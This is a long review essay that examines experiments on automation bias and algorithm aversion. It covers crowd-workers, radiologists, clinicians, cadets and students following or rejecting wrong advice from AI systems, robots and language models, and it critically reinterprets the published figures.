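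Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact. This counts against the idea that they believed the AI could see the images better than they could, because that belief would also be a reason to follow it when the decision mattered. But the effect doesn't show whether workers noticed the conflict or never looked. If a wrong label could hurt somebody, workers who give in to avoid discomfort have a stronger reason to resist, and those who skip looking to save effort have a stronger reason to look. Researchers could better distinguish the two groups by stopping the task right after a wrong answer and asking what was in the image, much as Reichenbach and colleagues did with the life-support readings.

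### The same wrong answer from a person

Because people might follow wrong advice from anyone, Liel and Zalmanson compared the AI's recommendations with identical ones that appeared to come from people. Workers followed the AI more often. Their first report, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (2020), had found that wrong advice labelled as AI was highly persuasive, even compared with advice labelled as coming from a crowd. The machine label itself seems to matter for these tasks.

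Experiments with robots often give the opposite result. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AI systems at once, summarises earlier work in which people doing simple perceptual tasks conformed less to robots and virtual avatars than to humans. But the results on robots are mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites two different versions of Asch's experiment. Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to robots, while Salomons and colleagues found that people did conform.

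One possible explanation is that the machines were compared with different kinds of human influence. Asch's volunteers faced several people in the same room who could hear them disagree. The crowd-workers got human advice on a screen from people they would never meet, which probably creates less pressure. Workers may also see an AI's advice on a work platform as coming from the employer, while a robot sitting at a table is more like another participant. If so, Liel and Zalmanson's result shows only that workers found this AI harder to contradict than an absent human adviser, not that machines are generally harder to contradict than people.

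In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Physicians are used to deferring to senior colleagues, so the human label may have carried more authority with them than with the crowd-workers.

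The difficulty of the task also matters. PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the number of dots in a picture and then saw two other estimates, one labelled AI and one labelled human. One was about 15 percent too high and the other about 15 percent too low, and the experimenters swapped the labels for half of the participants. As the headline suggests, people moved towards the estimate labelled AI. But a person who can't count the dots has no way to know that an estimate of 115 is wrong when the answer is 100, so the experiment shows which adviser people prefer when they are unsure, not whether they give up an answer they know.

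On moral questions, which have no agreed right answer, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI answers given without reasons had little influence. Participants who dismissed these answers as the mistakes of a "soulless machine" had clearly noticed that the AI disagreed with them, but kept their own opinion. When the AI gave reasons, it influenced people about as much as a human majority did.

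### The robot in the smoke

A well-known experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), seems to show something far more extreme than the crowd-workers' lapses. Each of the 26 participants first followed a robot to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly on the way. When a fire alarm went off a few minutes later and artificial smoke filled the hallway, all 26 followed the robot's directions to a way out.

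Nobody resisted, but the sample is small. If the 13 people who had seen the robot fail were typical, the true share who would follow it could still be as low as about 75 percent. Even that would be remarkable, especially since Manzey and colleagues found that people became more careful after seeing an aid fail.

However, the robot's advice was not obviously wrong. It pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, while the participants had come in through a marked door elsewhere. Those who had seen the robot fail knew it was unreliable, but no participant had direct evidence that the exit was unsafe or didn't exist. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still have the correct emergency exits stored.

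The participants may also have trusted the experimenters more than the robot. They had volunteered for a university study, and the experimenters had told them a few minutes earlier to follow this robot. They could reasonably have assumed that researchers would not let a dangerous robot guide people through a fire. Some may have suspected that the fire was staged and that the study required them to follow the robot. Under either explanation, everyone would follow it even without much faith in robots.

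Robinette and colleagues also tested more extreme robot failures in small exploratory groups. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, which is closer to an obviously wrong instruction. Most participants did not leave the way they had come in, but that doesn't mean they obeyed the robot, because someone who stood next to it waiting for help would not have left either.

The emergency seems to have mattered. Computerworld (2016) reported that without an emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This seems to be the reverse of Liel and Zalmanson's finding that people conform less when the stakes are high. The crowd-workers knew the right answer and had time to give it, so higher stakes may have given them a reason to stick to it, whereas someone in a smoky corridor has little time and may not be sure of the way out. *Understanding Human-Robot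 Trust During Emergencies*, a 2024 talk by Robinette's co-author Alan Wagner, considered how fight-or-flight instincts might affect people's decisions about robots.

### Radiologists and wrong mammogram ratings

Radiologists are a natural group to test because they read scans for a living. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a finding is, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

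| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. The very experienced readers had practised for more than 15 years on average, yet they gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The 45.5 percent is a rough estimate because there were only five of them.

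The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestions, so it does not show that bad advice cut accuracy from about 80 to 20 percent, as people often say. Seeing the right answer on the screen presumably accounted for some of the 80 percent. Averaged over all 27 radiologists, accuracy was about 81 percent with right suggestions, 27 percent with wrong ones, and roughly 65 percent across the 40 test mammograms. The suggestions made these radiologists worse overall only if they would have scored above 65 percent alone.

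It is also unclear how many of the wrong ratings were copied, because a reader who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category would count as incorrect too. The shares of correct ratings, about 20, 25 and 46 percent, are therefore minimum estimates of how often each group resisted. The readers evidently used their own judgement some of the time, since they rated almost one in five mammograms wrongly even when the suggestion was correct. Neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, so a wrong suggestion may not have been obviously wrong.

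A wrong BI-RADS category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, though Spichak (2024), in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, describes the fall as one in "cancer-detecting accuracy". A radiologist who rates a harmless finding as too suspicious may order an unnecessary biopsy. The inexperienced readers were more likely than the others to follow suggested categories that were too high.

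Sánchez adds that no real AI produced the suggestions, that their 30 percent error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, screening with a real AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. This is consistent with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues, because radiologists, like Skitka's students, can follow some wrong suggestions and still do better overall.

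Two smaller studies do have an unaided baseline. Spichak describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. They were right 87.2 percent of the time alone and 96.4 percent with AI. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining errors, which would be under 2 percent of the readings done with AI. In the other study, described by Sánchez, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the median reader caught 39 percent, compared with 71 percent without AI. The missed cancers were omission errors, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI failures.

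Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison to Dratsch's in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written case descriptions, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. The ten junior trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3 percent of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. The ten senior trainees scored 90.7 and 89.3 percent, so the wrong estimates made almost no difference to them.

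The trainees also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5, and the median rating for the wrong estimates was 1 among the senior trainees and 3 among the juniors. The seniors had evidently noticed the conflict and trusted the case description. The juniors seem to have had some doubts, but perhaps not enough to act on. The cases were also much harder for the juniors, who put only 44 percent of the malignant ones in the right BI-RADS group even when the estimate was correct. The experiment has no unaided group either, but it suggests that wrong advice does little harm to people who can do the task well and much more to those who can't.

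Experience may protect specialists less when they have to read the images themselves. The senior trainees worked from written descriptions of the scans, much as Skitka's scenarios told students what the gauges showed. Dratsch's very experienced readers had to find and judge the signs themselves, and they gave many more wrong answers.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) comes closer to showing what happens between a person's first judgement and their final one. Trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms with AI output and gave their reasons for any changes. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they became more or less confident without changing the rating, the main reason was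 trust in the AI. Not all of these changes were mistakes, but the trainees who overruled their first judgement must have known that the AI disagreed with it.

### Advice against one's own assessment

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that people playing a game for money followed AI advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. Just knowing that the advice came from an AI was enough to cause this overreliance.

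Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner's *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023) is an earlier description of the design and explains the game. A player can keep a sum of money or hand all of it to a partner, in which case it triples. The partner then keeps everything or returns half. If the sum is €10, handing it over brings back either €15 or nothing, so it pays on average only when the chance that the partner returns half is above two thirds. Players met a new partner every round. In one round, they received advice that was based on the partner's past decisions and labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert.

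Suppose a partner has kept the money in each of the last three rounds and the AI recommends handing it over. A player who expects to lose the money and hands it over anyway has noticed the conflict and followed the machine. The popular claim describes this behavior, which the flight experiments could not show. The researchers asked players for their own intuitions and ran a group without advice to see what people would normally do with the same partner.

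The advice was counterintuitive, however, not obviously wrong, because nobody could be certain what the partner would do next. A player might think an AI had found a pattern in the partner's decisions, but the advice came only once, so the player had no track record to justify that belief. Mistaken advice to keep the money could also hurt the partner, who would have received at least €15 from a player who trusted them. Klingbeil and colleagues report that overreliance often had undesired effects on third parties as well as on the person who took the advice.

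*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested 71 people, nearly all of them young students, on a simplified version of the game and found no special deference to AI. Participants followed the advice a little over 40 percent of the time whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from another participant, and time pressure made no difference. The thesis is weak evidence against the original result, because it replaced the live partner with a summary of three past moves and gave each player 32 pieces of advice instead of one. It also compared ChatGPT with an ordinary participant, whereas Klingbeil and colleagues, by Voorter's account, found that people followed ChatGPT more readily than they followed an expert.

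## How often people refuse machine advice, and when following it is reasonable

People also sometimes reject machine advice that is correct, or better than their own judgement. This is called algorithm aversion, and it can do as much harm as automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If people generally deferred to machines, experiments should find them accepting nearly all the advice they get, good or bad.

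### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by comparing its wings, wing tips and tail with a guide. They practised on five aircraft, learning after each answer whether it was right. They then completed ten test rounds, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured.

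In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation was wrong about half the time. The screen reminded participants of their first answer and let them keep or change it, so anyone who switched to the recommendation could see that it disagreed with their own answer. This makes the study a better test than the flight experiments of how people respond to a conflict they have noticed.

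The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. They counted a switch to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and a failure to switch to a correct one as algorithm aversion. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of cases and the cadets in 3.9 percent, while both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent.

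These percentages are easy to misread because of what they are percentages of. The totals, 1,592 cases for the public and 516 for the cadets, are about what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice, right and wrong together. Participants could follow wrong advice only when they got some, so the rates should be roughly twice as high. A statistical model in the same paper, restricted to wrong advice, confirms this:

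| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as published | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, out of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, as published | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Even the higher figures understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong and who therefore could not switch to the AI's wrong answer. If participants did about as well in the easier rounds as in practice, the public gave up about a third of their correct answers after wrong advice, and the cadets about a ninth. The public's share would be nearer a quarter if practice had improved their accuracy. Most people in both groups still kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it.

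The figure for rejecting correct advice has the opposite problem. If half of the public's 1,592 cases involved correct advice, the 718 "rejections" amount to nine in ten of those cases. In many of them, people probably had the right answer from the start and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Going by the practice scores, about half of the public and a quarter of the cadets would have started out wrong. Most of those members of the public, but only about half of those cadets, then ignored the correct advice. So people seem to have refused good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice, though by less than the published figures imply.

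The researchers suggest that military education made the cadets better at judging when to rely on AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, whereas this made almost no difference to the public. But the cadets were also much better at the task than the public, and they took the survey in 2025, three years later. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but their model didn't include every way a West Point class differs from an international sample.

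Members of the public found it hard to identify aircraft. Their 52 percent accuracy was barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, as the feedback in practice had shown them, so it was sensible to try switching to the AI's answer. It also made little difference in either group whether the adviser was an AI or a human, so people seem to have switched more from ordinary uncertainty than from special respect for machines.

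### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

Two well-known lines of research seem to contradict each other about whether people like taking advice from algorithms. The research on aversion begins with *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts. In some studies they predicted how well business students had done in their degree, and in others how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before the paid forecasts, some participants saw how a statistical model performed, some saw how a person performed (usually themselves), some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus.

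People made larger errors than the model every time, by 15 to 29 percent in the forecasts about students and by 90 to 97 percent in those about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of those who had watched both the model and a person, although 83 percent of them had seen the model do better. Seeing a person's mistakes did not significantly reduce the number who bet on the person.

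Part of the reaction was reasonable, because people had expected far too much. In the largest study, participants with no experience of the model thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Anyone who watched it work had good reason to think less of it, but not to prefer a forecaster who got two right. According to a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school, people mistakenly ask whether an algorithm will reach some target when they should ask whether it will beat human judgement.

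Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite, that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and could revise their estimate after receiving advice. Everyone was given the same figure, 163 pounds, but half were told it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first estimate to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm when predicting the ranking of pop songs and whether two strangers would find each other attractive.

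These results are consistent once we account for whether participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues gave no feedback, so their participants saw none. In the 2015 studies, too, participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later series of experiments, reports that the size of the visible errors also matters, and that aversion disappears as the AI's past errors get smaller.

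People are also more willing to choose an algorithm over someone else's judgement than over their own. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without feedback, 88 percent of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66 percent over themselves. People who feel competent are harder to persuade. National security professionals, for example, gave little weight to advice from any source, and with the algorithm's advice they were less accurate than members of the public. In one of the 2015 studies, people relied more on their own forecasts when a looser accuracy standard made the bonus easier to earn.

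People accept machine advice more readily when they have the final say. In the 2015 studies, participants had to choose whether they or the model would make all the paid forecasts. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. People using an aid in a cockpit or a word processor always have that kind of control, since they can reject any single suggestion.

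The flight experiments combined several conditions under which people tend to accept a machine's advice. Skitka's students got no feedback during the flights that counted, and they could overrule the aid at any time, though it was usually right. Manzey found that people check more carefully after catching an aid in a mistake, which looks like the same reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. This reaction is useful when people had been trusting the aid too much, but harmful when the aid was still better than they were.

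Even when people show algorithm appreciation, they are far from deferring to the algorithm. A weight of 0.45 means that people moved less than halfway towards the advice. In another of Logg's experiments, participants learned that the algorithm had drawn on estimates from 314 people, but they still moved only about a third of the way, even though moving nearly all the way would have made them more accurate. None of these tasks had an answer that participants could look up, so they show how people treat advice when they are unsure, not whether they accept an answer they can see is wrong.

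### Advice to doctors and nurses

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies, focusing on software that helps clinicians make decisions. They note that most research finds better overall performance with such software. But when the software gave wrong advice, it raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent.

That figure compares the errors of clinicians who received bad advice with those of clinicians working without it. It doesn't measure how often clinicians followed bad advice. If doctors on their own would get 30 of 100 difficult cases wrong, a 26 percent increase would bring that to about 38, with the software causing the extra eight errors.

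*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a simulation published in 2026, compared consultations in which doctors saw an AI's suggestions with others in which the AI ran in the background and its suggestions were hidden. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57 percent of cases if they could see its suggestion and in 40 percent if they couldn't. Most of the apparent obedience may therefore have been doctors and software making the same mistake independently. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, with only about 50 consultations in each.

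In a 2005 experiment by Dreiseitl and Binder, described in Goddard's doctoral thesis on automation bias, physicians kept their diagnosis in 76 percent of the cases where a computer disagreed with it and changed it in the other 24 percent. They were less likely to change it when they felt confident. The changes followed both good and bad advice, so some were improvements.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a large trial in which experts reviewed 1,000 cases where a language model had raised a red alert about a clinician's notes. The experts judged 92 percent of the model's outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought that 72 percent of the clinicians' decisions were unjustified. A clinician may have known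 something about the patient that was not in the notes, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the cases.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small pilot study, mostly of nurses, that found the opposite. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected at most 16 percent of the correct ones (112 of 680, including some missing answers). Accepting half of the wrong recommendations is a high rate, but we can't tell how many of those errors the AI caused without knowing what participants would have decided alone. They also accepted correct recommendations far more often than wrong ones, so they weren't following the advice indiscriminately.

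Patients' attitudes also depend on what they know about performance. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed research that had seemed to show that patients always prefer a human. They found that patients preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and preferred the AI when they knew it had done better.

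### When checking pays

Checking takes time and attention, so a person who follows a machine without checking is not necessarily being careless. Goddard remarks that mental shortcuts are useful when advice is reliable, and that the best possible answer may not be worth what it costs to find. Checking a recommendation pays when

(1 − reliability) × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

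Skitka's aid was right on about 88 of every 100 events, and students working without it were right on about 84. If a person checking such an aid catches 84 percent of its errors, 100 checks prevent about ten errors (100 × 0.12 × 0.84). Checking is therefore worthwhile if an error is at least ten times as burdensome as a check. A two-second check is worth doing if an error takes a minute to fix, but not if it takes ten seconds. With an aid that is right 99 times in 100, an error would have to be about 120 times as burdensome as a check.

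This calculation assumes that checking never does harm, but a person who is right only 84 percent of the time will sometimes check good advice and wrongly reject it. Suppose each event has two possible answers and the person and the aid make their mistakes independently. Over 100 events, someone who always preferred their own answer would correct about ten of the aid's errors but introduce about 14 new ones, and would finish with 84 right instead of 88. Checking therefore makes results worse, even if it takes no time or effort, unless it helps the person tell which answer is correct.

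Checking the gauges helped in the student flights because they were always accurate. But it took more than a glance per message, since students could catch the missing messages only by watching the gauges all the time.

The argument defends people who didn't check the machine's answer, but it is much weaker for people who checked, saw that the machine was wrong and followed it anyway, since they had already made the effort. They only had to decide which source was more likely to be right, and on an easy item that is seldom the machine. A person who is right 98 percent of the time and disagrees with an aid that is right 88 percent of the time should keep their own answer, which is about seven times as likely to be right as the aid's, on the same assumptions as before. The crowd-workers who mislabelled simple images on an AI's advice would need some other justification, such as fear of not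 being paid.

### Errors that bunch together

An average reliability of 88 percent doesn't show which events the aid gets wrong. Suppose 12 of the 100 events are engine failures, and the aid gets all of those wrong and everything else right. A pilot who always follows it will score 88, beating the unaided pilot's 84, but will mishandle every engine failure, and emergencies are a large part of the reason for having a pilot on board.

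If pilots know which kinds of event the aid handles badly, they can apply the inequality to those events alone. The aid's reliability is zero for engine failures, so checking them would almost always be worthwhile, and the other events would not need a check. If pilots can't tell in advance, they have to consider the average harm from the aid's errors, including the rare disasters. Suppose 11 of the 12 errors each do one unit of harm and the last does 1,000. The average harm per error is then about 84 units, and checking every event is worthwhile even if each check is eight times as bad as an ordinary error.

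People may be less likely to be right on the cases the aid gets wrong, because cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too. They would then catch fewer of the aid's errors than the calculation above assumed, which was 84 percent, the same as their overall accuracy. The doctors in the simulation reached the AI's wrong diagnosis 40 percent of the time without seeing its answer, and in those cases they would have had no disagreement to notice.

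Seeing a machine's wrong answer can make people even worse at checking it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, medical students made more errors of both kinds with faulty software than with none. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists did much worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones. A hospital that looked only at their overall accuracy would miss this gap.

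This matters most when an organisation employs someone to catch the machine's mistakes. A reviewer who approves everything from an aid that is right 88 percent of the time will also be right 88 percent of the time, but will have prevented no errors. One who caught 84 percent of the errors and never rejected good advice would be right about 98 percent of the time. To find out which kind of reviewer it has, the organisation would need to score separately the cases where the machine was wrong, and plant some if there are too few.

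## Experiments with language models that give wrong answers

Researchers also plant wrong answers in experiments with language models. Most of the aids described so far gave a short message, a flag or a rating. A language model can also give reasons, cite sources and answer objections, so people may accept a wrong answer because they found its argument convincing rather than because they failed to check.

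### Suggested numbers

The experiments closest to spell-checking involve no conversation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 crowd-workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the workers marked correct or incorrect. ("Scope" refers to the source of the emissions, such as the company's own operations or the electricity it buys.) The first three statements were all correct for some workers and all incorrect for others. Only the remaining seven counted towards the results, and four of them were incorrect.

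No language model wrote these statements. The researchers made them up by hand, imitating errors that language models had made with similar tables. How often workers caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| What was wrong with the number | Caught |
|---|---|
| A slip, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

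Workers could check a confused digit against the table on the same screen, so it is about as close to an obviously wrong answer as this task allows. They still accepted such numbers 18 percent of the time, which is within the range that Liel and Zalmanson found for easy images. Some of that 18 percent may be ordinary misreading, because nobody read the tables without a suggestion. The low figure for the definitions probably reflects difficulty more than deference. For another table, the AI's number was correct, but workers had to know a technical rule about purchased electricity to tell, and only 21 percent accepted it. If they deferred to the machine when confused, far more would have accepted it.

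The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less when correcting takes effort. Half of the workers had to type in the right number whenever they marked a statement incorrect. The extra effort made them let more errors through, but also reject fewer correct statements. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for workers who only had to click.

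About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with favourable views missed more errors than the sceptics, who rejected more correct statements. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference.

Whether the first three statements were right or wrong also made no difference. This seems to conflict with Manzey and colleagues' finding that people check more carefully after seeing an aid fail, but nobody told the workers which statements had been wrong. Workers who missed the early errors therefore had no failure to learn from, and even those who caught them could not be sure they were right.

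### Writing suggestions, with and without a reason

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) used suggestions from a real language model. Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 produce eight suggestions for each draft, four of them deliberately flawed. One recommended an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant source of data, a third misinterpreted the possible results, and the fourth would have put the hypothesis after a long introduction. The students saw an on-screen warning that AI content can include mistakes.

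One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Requiring students to write a reason cut their acceptance of flawed suggestions by more than a third without making them reject more of the sound ones. Part of the effect came from fewer students accepting all eight suggestions, although that difference alone fell just short of statistical significance. The published percentages imply that the other students also accepted fewer flawed suggestions, about 30 percent if they had to write a reason compared with about 49 percent if they did not.

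Without the requirement, students who accepted everything took a median of 53 seconds for all eight suggestions, or less than seven seconds each. The others took about two minutes. It is hard to compare a suggestion with one's own draft in seven seconds, so many of the students who accepted everything probably never looked. A third group could accept the whole list with a single choice, and 32 percent did. Making students click on each suggestion separately therefore seems to have had very little effect.

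A written reason requires more of students than a click or Skitka's "Verify" prompt, but their reasons were often poor. Only 14 of the 64 students rejected the invented theory and mentioned that it might be factually wrong. Twenty-four rejected it because it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument, and 18 of them gave no other reason. One asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" A student who reasons this way might well have accepted an invented theory that supported the proposal.

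Students did better with the faulty interpretation of results, and most of those who rejected it identified the mistake in the logic. They could find that mistake by reading the suggestion carefully, but they had to look up a reference or already know the field to discover that it was fictitious.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the writing requirement also took time and may have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad. But general suspicion probably doesn't explain the result, because students would then have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. Half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed and the exercise was ungraded, so the 65 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often students accept bad advice in ordinary use.

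### Does it help to know how the assistant works?

If people accept bad suggestions because they misunderstand language models, explaining how the models work should help. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing assistants. Each wrote a cover letter for a job. Whenever they pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue, two of which contained a planted spelling or grammar mistake. Half had watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others had watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

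People who had seen the longer video accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. The researchers had predicted the opposite. One explanation they offer is that understanding the system gave people too much confidence in it.

The evidence that the fuller explanation did harm is weak. In a pilot with eight people, 11 percent of the suggestions accepted by those who got the fuller explanation contained errors, compared with 22 percent for the others. In the main experiment, the groups did not differ significantly on this measure. The longer video may have tired people, and only 42 percent of those who watched it were native English speakers, compared with 67 percent of the others. The researchers found no sign that native language explained the result, but with 24 people in each group they could easily have missed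 an effect.

The interviews are more informative about how the errors got through. Participants in both groups had noticed that the assistant made mistakes. Some avoided the flawed suggestions, and others accepted one and then fixed it. Nobody described knowingly leaving a mistake in the letter. They chose suggestions mainly because the content fitted or the sentence sounded like something they would write. A person can know that an assistant makes grammar mistakes and still overlook one in a sentence chosen for another reason.

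### Five conversations with an adviser

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people could question the machine. They first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, whether it was right or wrong.

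Over the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

Most of the questions were hard. One was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, scaled down to the same size, would be smoother. The 90 students who answered all 30 questions without help got an average of 47 percent right, but the share of correct answers ranged from 19 to 88 percent depending on the question.

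The percentages below are the shares of participants who ended the fifth conversation agreeing with the adviser:

| Experiment | Average confidence beforehand | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

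In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one participants had been very unsure about. Without feedback, about nine in ten adopted the adviser's answer, whatever its record. This is not surprising, because their own answer was close to a guess and the adviser offered a fluent explanation. Following the adviser also did them little harm on average, since it was right in half of these final conversations.

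Feedback only partly taught people to tell good advisers from bad ones. In the first experiment, 61 percent still agreed with an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. In a survey afterwards, participants rated that adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Someone going only by its record would have picked the opposite answer. But people who know nothing about a question may find it hard to reject a detailed argument when their only reason to doubt it is the adviser's poor record.

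### Confident, right and persuaded

Only the third experiment, with 420 students, bears on the popular claim. This time the fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The 48 percent who followed an adviser with no successes had therefore all started with the right answer, even though the average score on the whole set of questions was 47 percent. The difference between 48 percent in this group and 38 percent in the other could easily be chance, as each group had only about 50 students. Across the two groups, somewhat more than four in ten students gave up a correct answer.

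These students had certainly noticed the conflict, because they had committed to an answer and changed it after the adviser disputed it. The flight experiments could not show that participants had noticed a conflict.

The questions were not easy, however, and the students' answers were less obvious than 95 percent confidence suggests. Of all the answers that students gave with at least 90 percent confidence, 45 percent were wrong. The researchers picked a confident answer that they knew was correct, but the student had no way to tell which of their confident answers were correct.

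Jones and colleagues accurately describe the 67 percent result as people learning to trust a helpful model, but in the fifth conversation that trust led two thirds of them from a right answer to a wrong one. Feedback protected students from an adviser that was always wrong, lowering its success at misleading them from 48 to 21 percent. But it made them more vulnerable to an adviser that had always been right until then, raising its success from 38 to 67 percent.

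Both reactions were sensible. By the fifth conversation, students with a helpful adviser had seen it answer four questions correctly, and two of their own four confident answers had turned out wrong. Skitka's students similarly had an aid that was right on most events, but they also had gauges they could rely on.

The questionnaire included some easy items to catch people who weren't paying attention, such as how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". In the third experiment, students answered 98 percent of these items correctly even before the researchers excluded anyone. The advisers never discussed these items. If an adviser had argued that "strawberry" has only two, the experiment would have tested the popular claim directly.

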